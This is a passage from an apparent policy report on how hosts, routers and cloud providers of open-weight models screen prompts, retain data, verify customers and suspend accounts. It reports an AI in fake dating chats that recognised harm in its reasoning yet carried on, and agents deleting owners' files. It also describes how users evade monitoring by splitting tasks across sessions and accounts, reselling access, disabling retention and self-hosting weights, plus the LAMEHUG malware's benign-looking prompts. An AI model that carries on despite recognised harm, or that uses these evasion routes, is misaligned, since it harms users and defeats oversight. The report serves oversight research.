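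OpenRouter's terms are more specific. OpenRouter may screen prompts and block any that break its terms, and this includes automated screening for known child sexual abuse material and malware (section 6.7). Such tools usually compare files with a database of already identified material, so they would probably miss a request to write new malware. The clause covers only what customers send, not what the model returns. When a customer uploads a file, the screening may run before, during or after OpenRouter passes the file to a model provider (section 6.9), so OpenRouter may discover a problem only after a model has processed the file.

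OpenRouter also runs a model that sorts prompts into categories, without storing them, for statistics such as its public rankings (section 6.5). It does not link the results to accounts. This shows that a router can use a model to classify customers' prompts without keeping a copy, although OpenRouter's sorting has no safety purpose.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Agreement* (2026) allows the company to apply "automated risk classification" to prompts and outputs before deleting them, solely to detect breaches of its contract (section 2.4). The agreement doesn't list the risks or require OpenRouter to run the check. If OpenRouter does run it, the check could cover both sides of an agent's conversation, including the model's requests to use tools.

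OpenRouter makes its firmest claim about unauthorised adversarial testing, which includes jailbreaking. It warns in its terms that its own monitoring systems and those of model providers "will" flag any such testing, and that providers will probably end the customer's access (section 8). These systems probably miss some attempts, so the warning may mainly be a deterrent.

| Safeguard | Closed model from its developer | Together AI | OpenRouter |
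|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes in unmodified models, but customers can fine-tune | Depends on the model the customer picks |
| Filter on requests | Anthropic blocks high-risk biology on its stronger models | None described in the terms | Screening for known child abuse material and malware, and possibly risk classification |
| Stored text | OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default | Only if the customer allows it | Not by default, with exceptions |
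| Account investigations | Anthropic has a dedicated team | A right to monitor, with no routine described | A right to investigate complaints, with no routine described |

### What zero data retention changes

The privacy case for zero data retention is strong. The accounting firm's agent reads clients' tax records, and the clients would not want a company they have never heard of to store copies, which can also leak.

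A filter can still work under zero data retention, but investigators can't review past activity. Anthropic recently searched thirty days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It could not have run that search without stored records. In its report, Anthropic says that offering advanced biological capabilities safely requires data retention and checks on who the user is.

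OpenRouter's promise of zero data retention has exceptions that are not entirely consistent. Its agreement defines zero data retention as not storing the content of requests after they finish, apart from short-lived technical copies and records that the law requires (section 1.19). Section 9 limits the exceptions to these two, but section 2.4 also lets OpenRouter keep prompts and outputs "as necessary to address malicious use". This could leave customers and OpenRouter employees unsure which terms apply, for example when an employee wants to keep evidence of a fraud.

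The definition of "content" also excludes "abuse monitoring metadata", so OpenRouter could delete a conversation but keep a record that the account triggered a fraud warning. This is a sensible compromise, because repeated warnings can reveal a pattern even when nobody can read the conversations.

OpenRouter sorts the hosts it sends requests to into three tiers by what data they keep. Some have zero retention. Others have "safety retention", meaning they may keep prompts and replies from any request, but only to prevent abuse. The rest keep data for a stated period and may train models on it. Customers can restrict their requests to hosts with zero retention, although OpenRouter relies on those hosts' own statements and doesn't guarantee that they comply. Safety retention would be more useful to an investigator, but any customer can avoid it by changing a setting, whether to hide fraud or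 only to protect their privacy.

Customers can also keep their own records. OpenRouter's Private Prompt Storage saves a customer's prompts and outputs, and OpenRouter may use them only to display them back to that customer. These records could help the accounting firm find out which folders its agent deleted and why, if someone had turned the feature on beforehand.

### Hosts that cannot read the prompts

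Some designs prevent the host from seeing prompts. In a trusted execution environment, a chip keeps a program and its data in a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't look into. The chip also produces cryptographic evidence of which program is running there. Ansari estimates that this is two or three years away for ordinary AI services. Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips already support it, but none of the four large companies he studied (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered it through its model API.

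Even a host that can't read prompts could, in principle, filter them by putting a filter inside the sealed area next to the model. An outsider could use the chip's evidence to confirm that the filter was running. This would block some harmful requests while still protecting the accounting firm's clients. Investigators would have little information, because the host would learn at most that the filter had blocked something.

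### What an agent's transcript reveals

An agent's program resends the earlier steps with each request, so a filter can assess a long task as a whole even under zero data retention. If the host deletes everything after step thirty, for example, the request for step thirty-one will include most of it again.

The model can't connect work in one session with work in another on a different day. The customer's program also controls what the model receives, so a dishonest user could add a fake message in which a manager approves everything.

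Agents also make it easier to divide a job into parts that look harmless. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that was using several copies of Claude at once to develop missile guidance software. One copy wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. The group also split its work across sessions so that no single session revealed what the software was for. If such a group used open-weight models, it could send each part to a different host.

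The host may also be able to read the model's reasoning, which many recent models write out before they answer. OpenAI shows its customers only summaries, but a host that runs an open-weight model generates the full text on its own machines. An agent might write something like "These may not be duplicates, but the user doesn't want questions", which would be a useful warning. However, research that Ansari cites shows that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. A warning also helps only if something acts on it. In a few of the fake dating conversations, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, for example when a user was seriously ill or in distress, but carried on in character.

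Even with a complete and accurate transcript, the host can't be sure what the customer authorised or what actually happened. If a shop's agent cancels forty orders with a supplier and receives the reply "success" each time, the host can't tell whether the owner wanted the cancellations or whether the supplier had already shipped the goods.

### The trouble with rare events

Serious misuse is probably rare among a host's customers, which makes it hard to detect even with a good filter. Suppose a host handles 10 million agent sessions in a month, and 100 of them are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. These numbers are invented, and the filter is arguably better than a host could expect.

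The filter flags 90 of the 100 harmful sessions and about 10,000 (0.1%) of the 9,999,900 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 10,090 flagged sessions is harmful. If a person needs ten minutes to review each, the work takes about 1,700 hours a month, enough to occupy around ten full-time employees. For half of the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless session in 110,000.

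The host could instead block every flagged session automatically. Although this would interrupt only one customer session in a thousand, stopping an agent partway through a task can leave files partly moved or a refund incomplete, and some of the affected customers will have urgent work, as Hugging Face did. Zero data retention makes human review harder, because the reviewer may have the flag but no text from the session.

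Grouping the flags by account makes harmful use much easier to find. Suppose the 100 harmful sessions come from five accounts with twenty sessions each. The filter would flag about eighteen sessions in each account. If the 10,000 false flags fell at random across a million other accounts, hardly any of those accounts would have even three. In practice, false flags would cluster, because security testers and toxicologists set off filters every day, but reviewers would still have a much shorter list. A host therefore has good reason to keep a record of flags even if it deletes the conversations. A determined user can respond by spreading the work over more accounts. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI sent requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

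The numbers are quite different for careless delegation, which is presumably much more common. If one session in a thousand were dangerously careless, the same filter would flag about 9,000 careless sessions and 10,000 others, so nearly half of the flags would be correct. A false alarm would also do less harm, because the sensible response is to warn the customer, not ban them. But no host could build a filter this accurate from the transcript alone, because the host can't see permissions or backups.

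### Patterns that don't require reading prompts

Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, described how a company might look for patterns in customers' use. They wrote about services such as facial recognition, before people used language models as agents. They noted that these companies charged by use and so already recorded every transaction for billing. A monitoring system could start from those records and add requests, replies and data generated along the way.

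The system would then check for "misuse indicators". For facial recognition, these include an unusually high rate of requests or many faces in one image, which might point to mass surveillance, and repeated searches for the same person, which might point to someone tracking an individual. The system could also compare customers with their own past behaviour and with one another, which might reveal unforeseen kinds of misuse. Javadi and colleagues presented this as a concept and did not test it. They stress that such signs would often only suggest misuse and would need further investigation.

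Some of these safeguards would work for agents. A host could notice a runaway agent from billing records, without reading any of its text, then slow the account down and email the owner. But an agent can delete a shared drive in a dozen requests at a normal pace, which would not look unusual in the billing records.

### What hosts could already buy or build

Ansari's taxonomy of September 2026 is the most systematic attempt to establish which of these tools exist. Six of its twenty mechanisms monitor what a service is doing, seven verify that the evidence is trustworthy, and seven enforce limits. Ansari used academic work and vendors' documentation from May 2026 to rate how ready each mechanism was, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and chose the more pessimistic rating when sources disagreed.

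The fifteen mechanisms he rated deployable include measuring how much text each request uses, linking requests to accounts, filtering outputs, limiting request rates, isolating tools in sandboxes and shutting down a running service. Two more, including trusted execution environments, need a few years of engineering. Another two, including mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, need basic research. He considers energy monitoring for individual requests speculative.

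A second person rated seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it (1 would be perfect agreement). Seven items are too few to estimate agreement well, and Ansari warns against relying on either figure.

More importantly, a "deployable" rating means that at least one major company sells something that could serve as the mechanism's technical basis, but the mechanism may still work poorly as a safeguard. Ansari also assessed each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, ranging from developers to end users and covering three levels of skill. Output filtering was adequate against two, partly adequate against five and inadequate against the other five. No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the service itself.

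None of the four vendors is a specialist host, and Ansari says the wider use of open-weight models limits his findings. His ratings therefore suggest what Together AI or Fireworks could install, but they don't show whether either company has installed it.

The most relevant tools against careless delegation limit what an agent may do. Anthropic's computer-use feature, for example, has classifiers that look for prompt injection and can ask for confirmation before an action. OpenAI's agent-building toolkit supports human approval. But agent developers have to choose to use such features, and some other tools on Ansari's list only check that a tool request has the right form. A host could make confirmation the default and let customers turn it off, though the host would still have trouble reaching a person through the agent's program.

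Javadi and colleagues identified two legal reasons why a company might avoid looking closely at what its customers do, so cost may not be the main obstacle to monitoring. One reason is data protection. Prompts can reveal people's health, religion or other sensitive matters, and European law would probably require those people's explicit consent before a company could process such data for monitoring. But the company would have to process the data to find out whose consent it needs.

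The other reason is liability. Under the European rules of the time, a company that passively stored material for its users was generally not liable for illegal content it didn't know about. It was unclear whether AI services qualified for this protection. If they did, they could have lost it by actively monitoring, and they would have had to act quickly on anything illegal they found. Javadi and colleagues thought companies might therefore prefer to "play dumb". The European Union has since replaced those rules, but hosts' contracts still put most losses on the customer, so closer monitoring mainly gives a host more work. A legal duty to monitor could change this. Javadi and colleagues thought it might also solve the consent problem, because European data protection law allows the processing of sensitive data when another law requires it for a substantial public interest.

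## Do Amazon, Microsoft and Google check more than the specialist hosts?

Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell both open-weight and closed models, so a reader can compare how each company treats the two. Amazon's catalogue is Bedrock, part of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Microsoft's is Foundry, part of its Azure cloud. Google's is Model Garden, part of Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which was called Vertex AI until April 2026.

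Amazon, Microsoft and Google do check more than Together AI or DeepInfra in some ways, but Amazon and Google reserve their closest monitoring for a short list of models, all of them closed. It is reasonable to expect the three companies to be stricter, since they have more staff, have dealt with abuse of their servers for years, and count among their customers many banks and hospitals with their own compliance departments.

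### Managed APIs and rented machines

Google Cloud offers twenty open-weight models for text as "managed" APIs, including versions of DeepSeek, Llama, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and gpt-oss. Google runs these models on its own machines, and customers send requests to Google's address, much as they would with Together AI. Google added DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model for agents and coding, on October 14, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Some of these models have a second entry in Model Garden, for customers who would rather install the weights themselves on machines they rent from Google. The two entries are easy to confuse, but the managed one has "API Service" in its name.

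Amazon offers the two routes as separate products. Bedrock is the managed route, and its open-weight models include OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama. SageMaker lets customers deploy models on machines in their own account.

Microsoft itself sells some of the models in its catalogue, and these have included open-weight models from DeepSeek and Meta. Other open models come from Hugging Face or the specialist host Fireworks AI, and Microsoft classes them as "Non-Microsoft Products". Microsoft also offers "managed compute", which is closer to self-hosting than its name suggests. Microsoft puts the weights on virtual machines (rented shares of a physical computer) dedicated to one customer, who manages the machines.

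On a managed API, every prompt passes through the cloud company's software, which can classify it before the model answers. When customers deploy the weights themselves, prompts go to software the customers control, and the cloud company sees little more than a GPU rental firm would. A fraudster worried about the filters on a managed model could therefore switch to a self-deployed copy within the same cloud account.

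A cloud company can monitor models that customers deploy themselves. AWS runs automated classifiers on customized versions of its own Nova models even when customers deploy them on SageMaker, according to its *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. This probably works because Nova is closed, so a customer who dislikes the check can't take the model elsewhere. A customer using DeepSeek could avoid such a check by running the model's open weights on an ordinary rented machine.

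### The closest monitoring is for closed models

The clearest comparison is between OpenAI's closed models and its open-weight gpt-oss models, since they share a developer and a cloud. According to the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, when a classifier flags an exchange with one of OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days for further automated checks. The rule exempts gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b and two related open-weight models.

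AWS monitors the use of Anthropic's most capable models more closely. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all prompts and replies for up to 30 days, and its staff may read the ones a classifier flags.

It is harder to tell what AWS does with requests to gpt-oss. AWS says it "may use" automated abuse detection on Bedrock. In an earlier version of the page where it says this, AWS explained that classifiers sort prompts and replies by type of harm, such as incitement to violence, and look for repeated violations. It said it might run them on other developers' models, including fine-tuned ones, and might pass the resulting statistics to those developers. Neither version commits AWS to running classifiers on any particular open-weight model.

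The firmest commitment concerns images of child sexual abuse, which AWS checks for on Bedrock generally. AWS may block the request, review the image and report it to the authorities.

Google has a similar division. It classes certain models from other developers as "Advanced AI" and keeps logs of every prompt and reply to them for up to 30 days. Both Google and the developers run automated tools on the logs. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* lists the models in this category, including all versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and four families of GPT models. Google says no other OpenAI model on its platform is in the category, which excludes gpt-oss.

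Google Cloud turns off prompt logging by default for managed open models and applies its zero data retention policy to them. This default is therefore at least as private as what a Together AI customer gets by changing a setting.

One explanation is that the closed models are more capable and so more dangerous if misused. That must be part of it, because older closed models are also exempt from data retention. AWS's *Data retention* gives Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, as an example of a model whose text Bedrock never keeps, whatever the customer's settings.

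The other explanation is that some developers make human review a condition of selling their models on Bedrock, and AWS reviews text only for those models. DeepSeek could not impose this condition for R1, because the MIT licence already lets AWS run the model without asking. A developer that publishes weights under such a licence therefore cannot require cloud companies to monitor the model's use. If open-weight models become as dangerous as Fable, cloud companies would monitor them only if they chose to or a law required it.

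Model developers don't see the text either. AWS runs each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter, and Google does not share prompts to open models with third parties. This should reassure a company that wants to use a Chinese model without sending data to China, but it also means that DeepSeek can't learn from misuse of its models, as with other hosts. Anthropic is better able to learn from misuse of its own models on Google's platform, where customers of Fable 5 must agree to share their data with Anthropic.

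### Microsoft goes by who sells the model

Microsoft mainly distinguishes between models it sells and models it only lists, and models in either group can be open or closed. Microsoft has evaluated the models it sells against its own responsible AI standards. It has not evaluated the models it only lists, which include Anthropic's closed models and the open ones from Hugging Face and Fireworks AI.

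For the models it sells, Microsoft uses software and staff to analyse prompts and replies, looking for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a breach of its Code of Conduct. These models also come with "Guardrails", formerly called content filters. Microsoft says customers can use most of these models without registering, but need approval to modify the Guardrails or the abuse monitoring.

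Bedrock customers can add or remove filters themselves, and AWS describes extra screening of prompts as something customers "can implement". A fraudster who uses DeepSeek through Bedrock can therefore leave Amazon's optional filter off, but on Azure he would have to apply to Microsoft to turn filtering off and presumably give a reason.

But it applies to only some of the catalogue. If the fraudster picks a copy of the same model from Hugging Face and runs it on managed compute, he manages the machine that receives his prompts. So the same weights can have very different safeguards depending on which catalogue entry a customer chooses.

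### Customers who can opt out

On Bedrock, customers choose a data retention setting, which can be as low as "none". They can set it for a single project or for a whole account in one region, and the project's setting takes priority. If a model requires more retention than the customer allows, Bedrock rejects the request. A company that chooses "none" would get an error from Claude Fable 5 but could still use gpt-oss. The setting is meant to protect confidential data, but it also steers anyone who wants to avoid storage, including criminals, away from the models that AWS watches most closely.

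Some large customers can avoid having their text stored, even for Fable. Members of AWS's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme get zero data retention until the end of 2026. After that, AWS plans to store their text but let them hold the encryption keys.

Google's monitoring depends on the customer's contract. For most of Google's own models, a classifier flags suspicious activity, and Google may store the prompts for up to 90 days and let authorized employees read them. This applies only to customers on Google's standard online terms. Customers with a separate contract, the Google Cloud Master Agreement, are exempt by default. An older version of the Google Cloud page describing this procedure also had a form for requesting an exemption, but Google has since removed the form.

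Microsoft lets "managed customers" apply for changes to their abuse monitoring. In 2025 documentation for its OpenAI service, the company warned that detection may be less accurate without human review.

The exemptions tend to go to customers the cloud companies already know. This makes some sense for malicious use, because a hospital group that has negotiated a contract with Google is unlikely to be a front for romance fraud. It makes less sense if the customer resells access to people the cloud company doesn't know. Knowing the customer also doesn't help with careless delegation, since a large company can give an agent too much access as easily as a small one can, and usually has more files to lose.

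### Rules on serious decisions and on agents

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have rules on high-stakes decisions that go further than the four contracts from specialist hosts and routers. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* forbids automated decisions that materially harm people's rights "without human supervision in high-risk domains". Its examples include employment, health care, finance, housing and insurance. Amazon's Responsible AI Policy and Microsoft's Code of Conduct also call for human oversight of decisions with serious consequences for people.

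A landlord who lets an agent reject tenants on its own would break Google's policy, even if he thought the agent was fairer than he was. The policy doesn't cover an agent that deletes its owner's files, because that isn't a decision about another person's rights. Someone whose bot trades their own savings overnight probably wouldn't break the policy either, although it lists finance.

Developers' policies can add limits. AWS tells government customers to check each developer's policy before building, because some restrict automated decision-making, surveillance or police work. A model with an MIT licence has no such limits, so only Amazon's own rules apply. Customers may not notice the difference, because AWS has made licence acceptance automatic on Bedrock.

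Of the three, only Google has a change log that shows separate terms for "Agentic AI Services", which it added in April 2025. They apply to its own agent products, such as Co-Scientist, a research assistant. Google Cloud's *ADDITIONAL TERMS FOR GENERATIVE AI PREVIEW PRODUCTS* forbid customers to use Co-Scientist's suggestions without first reviewing, testing and adapting them. So Google is willing to strictly require human review by contract, at least for a product where an unchecked suggestion could ruin an experiment. Such a requirement would be harder to write for a general-purpose model, which may be used for tasks as different as summarising emails and moving money.

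### Tools that let an administrator overrule an employee

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are furthest ahead of the specialist hosts in the tools they sell for controlling agents. In June 2026 Google Cloud released Agent Gateway, which manages an agent's connections to other systems. Since September, customers have been able to use it to trace a request from the agent to the tools it reaches. They can also write "semantic governance policies" for an agent's tool requests, and a policy engine denies any request that breaks them. Google also sells sandboxes for agents.

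A policy against deleting client records protects against careless delegation much better than a filter for dangerous text, because it blocks the action whatever anyone intended. Ordinary cloud permissions can do the same. If the accounting firm kept its shared drive in a cloud account, someone could give the agent a login that can read and move files but not delete them. The storage service would then refuse any deletion the agent requested. This works whichever model the agent uses and wherever the model runs.

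All of this is optional, but in a larger organisation a careful person can often switch it on for careless colleagues. An AWS administrator can write a rule that applies to every account in the company and that employees can't override. AWS's example rule allows only models from Amazon and Anthropic, which would stop staff from using any other developer's open-weight model through Bedrock. Another Amazon service, GuardDuty, can warn a company about suspicious behaviour. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* gives the example of someone who logs in from a new location and removes the company's filters.

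The accounting firm presumably has no administrator, so it would gain little from this. Administrators can also use the same powers to reduce oversight. One of Amazon's sample rules forces zero data retention on an administrator's whole company, so nobody there can choose a setting that lets AWS keep text.

For ten of its managed open models, Google by default charges 90% less for text it has recently processed, which cuts the cost of an agent that keeps resending its conversation. Google doesn't guarantee that the discount will apply every time. It also advertises GLM 5.2 for "long-horizon agentic" tasks, meaning long jobs with many steps. A customer can therefore run an agent for hours at a low price without opening the page about governance policies.

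### What the clouds do after they notice a problem

All three companies may contact a customer before they cut off access. AWS emails the address on the account to ask about suspicious use and may suspend customers who don't comply or respond. Google's employees may ask for an explanation, and may suspend or terminate access if the behaviour continues or is severe. Microsoft notifies customers of possible abuse and advises them to be ready to respond to avoid an interruption.

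An email reaches a person, while a message to the agent's program might not. Email would be a good way to tell a small business that its agent seems to be running unsupervised, although the companies describe these messages as inquiries into possible violations. But email is slow, and an agent can finish deleting a drive before anyone opens the message. The extra checks on stored text at AWS also happen "offline", after the model has replied.

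The cloud providers can also withdraw a model from all customers. InfoQ (2026) reported that on June 12, three days after Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appeared on Bedrock, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to them because of a US export control directive. Fable 5 later returned. AWS could remove an open-weight model just as quickly, but customers who had downloaded the weights could keep running them on rented machines, possibly ones rented from Amazon.

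The table compares the three for open-weight models on the managed route. The Microsoft column covers only models that Microsoft sells itself.

| Power | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Foundry | Google Model Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify users | AWS account with a contact address | Azure account, with no registration form for most models | Google Cloud account |
| Observe use | Automated classifiers may run, and gpt-oss is exempt from the storage rule for OpenAI's models | Software and staff analyse prompts and replies, unless Microsoft approves a change | Prompt logging is off by default |
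| Block requests | Can block apparent child abuse images, and customers may add filters | Guardrails apply unless Microsoft approves a change | Customers may add policies that deny an agent's tool requests |
| Cut off access | Can suspend customers who break the rules or don't reply | Can interrupt service after a notification | Can suspend or terminate after severe or repeated abuse |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have better rules than the specialist hosts, especially on decisions about other people, but rules do little if nobody checks for breaches. By default, only Microsoft is clearly stricter with open-weight models, and only with the ones it sells itself. Amazon and Google promise about as little monitoring of these models as Together AI does. The big cloud companies probably know their large customers better than a specialist host knows someone who signed up with a credit card, but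 Google and Microsoft treat that knowledge partly as a reason to monitor those customers less. Their biggest advantage in preventing careless delegation is their permission systems, which protect only customers who have someone to set them up.

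## Do hosts know who their customers are, and do they cut them off?

A person can start buying model access from OpenRouter with an email address, a password and $5. The terms of OpenRouter and Together AI don't describe any "know-your-customer" check for ordinary customers, such as asking for a passport or company records, as a bank normally would.

### Opening an account

| | OpenRouter | Together AI |
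|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 18 | 13, with a parent's agreement where the customer is too young to consent |
| Contact details | Email address or similar | Email address and user name |
| Ways to pay | Major credit cards, Alipay, or the cryptocurrency USDC | Any valid payment method, though a bank transfer must clear first |
| First payment | At least $5 | A prepaid balance, with no amount in the terms |
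| Free use | 50 requests a day on certain models | None described in the terms |
| Identity or business check | None described in the terms | None described in the terms |

OpenRouter forbids customers to misrepresent their identity or open several accounts (section 7). This rule gives OpenRouter a reason to close a false account but doesn't help it find one. OpenRouter may also ask customers for information or certificates to confirm that they comply with a model's terms, and may suspend those who don't provide them (section 5.9). It could therefore ask for company papers from a customer it already suspected.

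Some of OpenRouter's identity rules exist because model suppliers want them. Some suppliers don't allow customers from particular countries or organisations, so OpenRouter bans those customers from using the suppliers' models and from hiding their location to get around the ban (section 5.7). It also tries to tell the supplier which country a request comes from, but warns that it can't always get this right (section 6.8). The MIT licence doesn't restrict use by country or organisation.

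OpenRouter asks even less of customers who use its free models. Its terms require customers to buy credit before sending API requests, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a small free allowance for new users and a set of free models. The FAQ is probably closer to what happens in practice. Customers can send the free models a total of 50 requests a day. The accounting firm's agent needed about a dozen to delete the shared drive, so it could have done this without the firm paying anyone.

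OpenRouter customers who buy $10 of credit can send the free models up to 1,000 requests a day and 20 a minute. They keep the daily limit even if their balance later falls, according to OpenRouter's support page. Free access lets students and hobbyists try models before spending money, but customers who never buy credit leave no payment trail.

### What a payment reveals

When a customer pays OpenRouter by card, Stripe processes the payment. The bank that issued the card has usually checked the cardholder's identity, so OpenRouter benefits from the bank's check. The police could ask the bank for the cardholder's name, probably with a court order.

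The payment shows who paid, how much and when, but not who wrote the instructions or what the agent did. If forty employees use an account on one company card, tracing the payment leads to the company's finance department, and if a fraudster uses a stolen card, it leads to the card's owner.

Cryptocurrency customers pay from their own wallets through Coinbase, another payment processor. USDC is a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar, and anyone can follow its transfers on a public ledger. But the ledger records wallet addresses, not names, so investigators usually need an exchange or another company to identify a wallet's owner. OpenRouter requires customers to promise that their cryptocurrency isn't the proceeds of crime.

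Prepayment can also protect careless customers. An agent stuck in a loop on OpenRouter stops when the credit runs out, unless its owner has turned on automatic top-ups. This matters more because OpenRouter sets no hard rate limits on paid models. Under Together AI's terms (section 6.1), customers authorise the company to charge them again whenever their balance falls below a threshold, so a runaway agent could keep spending.

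A low balance limits the bill, though, not the damage. Deleting a shared drive would probably cost very little.

### Resale and shared accounts

Both companies forbid customers to resell access to models but let them build products, so a shop can offer a chatbot that runs on Together AI. A host may struggle to tell a reseller from a company with a product, because in both cases one account sends requests for many people the host has never dealt with.

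Okta's *free tokens for sale* describes how reselling model access has become a business. Some resellers connect to several suppliers through a gateway, either software they run themselves or a router such as OpenRouter. If one supplier closes a reseller's account for abuse, the reseller's customers may hardly notice.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found China-linked hackers experimenting with similar methods. One group used software that combines several accounts and splits their cost. Another tried to use a program that automatically opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Most of the services involved sell closed models, such as Gemini and Claude, so the report doesn't show how common this is at hosts of open-weight models. But a host that asks for only an email address and a card would presumably be an easier target.

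Misuse is also harder to find by counting each account's warnings when people share accounts. The hypothetical filter described earlier flags about eighteen of a fraudster's twenty sessions, which stands out if he has his own account.

Now suppose he buys access from a reseller whose account handles 50,000 sessions a month. The filter flags his eighteen sessions and about fifty harmless ones (0.1%). A legitimate app of the same size would also produce about fifty flags, and the number probably varies between apps by more than eighteen. If the host spots the problem and closes the account, it also cuts off everyone else who uses it.

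Routers can also prevent hosts from knowing who their customers are. A host may know only that a request came from OpenRouter, while OpenRouter knows which account sent it. Hosts listed on OpenRouter can report accounts that abuse their service without knowing the customer's name, but OpenRouter's FAQ doesn't explain what happens after a report. If customers use OpenRouter with a key from their own account at a host, the host has a direct relationship with the account holder.

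### Stricter identity checks

Anthropic has gone further with its closed models. According to Okta, it said in April 2026 that it would ask some new customers for a government ID and a live selfie. Such checks make each new account more expensive to open, which matters to someone who needs hundreds of them. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) found sellers on criminal forums advertising image generators for beating identity checks.

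Identity checks also reduce privacy. A journalist or a dissident may have good reason not to send a passport scan to a company that also handles their prompts.

And identity checks do almost nothing about careless delegation, since the accounting firm would pass any check a bank could think of.

### The power to suspend

Together AI may suspend a customer if they break its terms, if their bill is five days overdue, or if the law requires it. It may also act to prevent "a credible risk of harm or liability" to itself or a third party (section 10.2). It can do so even if the customer hasn't broken its terms, so the clause covers some uses missing from Together AI's list of forbidden uses. The student whose agent scanned a hospital's computers may not have broken any specific rule, but the hospital is a third party and the risk to it is fairly obvious.

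The clause fits the accounting firm less well. The firm is the customer, so the loss of its own files wouldn't count as harm to a third party. But its clients are third parties, and Together AI could argue that the loss of their tax records would harm them.

Together AI also promises to take reasonable steps to give written notice before it suspends anyone. Notice is fair to customers who have done nothing wrong, but it could also give a fraudster time to finish the fraud. The phrase "reasonable steps" probably allows Together AI to skip the notice in an emergency.

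OpenRouter has broader powers. It may close any account "for any reason or no reason", with or without notice (section 9). It may also cut off a customer's access to a model if it reasonably believes the customer has broken or may break that model's terms, or if the model's supplier asks it to (section 5.5). The customer then has to settle the matter with the supplier, which may be a company they didn't know they were using.

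Another clause lets OpenRouter suspend or limit an account or its keys to protect itself, a third party or the customer (section 3.2). The clause is in a passage about stolen passwords and keys, so OpenRouter probably wrote it with those in mind, but the wording would also let the company pause an agent that was wrecking its owner's files. OpenRouter could also use limits to slow the agent down, which is much milder than closing the account.

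These threats carry little financial penalty. A customer who breaks OpenRouter's terms loses any unused credit, which may be less than $5. OpenRouter refunds the credit within thirty days if it removes a customer for another reason.

The contracts don't show how often either company uses these powers, and neither company promises in its suspension clauses to publish how many accounts it closes or why. Anthropic's and Google's threat reports describe bans in some detail, but those bans concern their own closed models, so they aren't evidence of how strict a specialist host is.

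The contracts are also vague about when a company would go to the police. OpenRouter acknowledges that US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and it reserves the right to report uploaded files to the authorities. It makes no similar commitment to report a prompt that reveals a planned fraud.

### Malware that asked Qwen for commands

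An espionage operation shows what hosts might see of a serious crime. Ukraine's national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described it in *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025). The attackers posed as a ministry official and emailed government bodies from a hijacked account. The attachment contained a program, which CERT-UA calls LAMEHUG, that gathered details about the computer, searched the user's folders for documents and sent what it found to the attackers. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services.

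The LAMEHUG malware sent descriptions of tasks to a language model, which wrote the commands that malware usually contains already. The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the program reached it through Hugging Face's API, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, analyzed samples of the program and found that Hugging Face acted as a router, passing the requests to a host called Hyperbolic.

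Simonovich published the two prompts. One was a request for Windows commands to list the computer's hardware, running programs and network details and save them in a text file. The other was a request for commands to copy office documents, PDFs and text files into a single folder. Neither contained anything about stealing or sending data, because the malware's own code handled that. An office administrator making an inventory and a backup might request the same commands, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests had little reason to refuse these.

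The program then ran the commands without checking them. It sent the results to the attackers' server, not back to the model, so Hyperbolic could not have seen the stolen documents in later requests. The host could therefore see less of what LAMEHUG did than it could with most agents.

The prompts look much more suspicious together than one at a time. Simonovich estimated that the malware used about 270 Hugging Face tokens, the strings that identify an account to the API. Word-for-word identical requests under so many tokens would be odd. Hugging Face was better placed to notice this than Hyperbolic, because it checked the tokens. It would normally also have seen the internet addresses the requests came from, some of which might have belonged to Ukrainian government offices.

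After Simonovich's article appeared on July 23, 2025, the known versions of the malware would have been even easier to spot. A host could have searched incoming requests for the published sentences without storing anyone's prompts. The attackers could have reworded those sentences in a new version, but copies already on victims' computers would have kept sending the old text.

It is unclear what Hugging Face and Hyperbolic did. Neither Simonovich nor Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions a response from either company, and CERT-UA's English notice doesn't name them. Google, which calls the program PROMPTSTEAL, described it as the first malware it had seen query a language model in a live operation. In the same report, Google says it disabled the accounts and other assets behind a different, experimental program that called Gemini. Hugging Face may well have cancelled the tokens without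 announcing it, since companies often keep security work quiet, and these reports were written to warn possible victims rather than to judge hosts.

Google also found newer samples that were better at hiding what they did, but it doesn't say whether they came before or after CERT-UA's warning. Simonovich thought the whole operation was an experiment, partly because the code was basic and did nothing to disguise its use of AI. An attacker who disguised that use would be harder to catch.

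### Stolen keys

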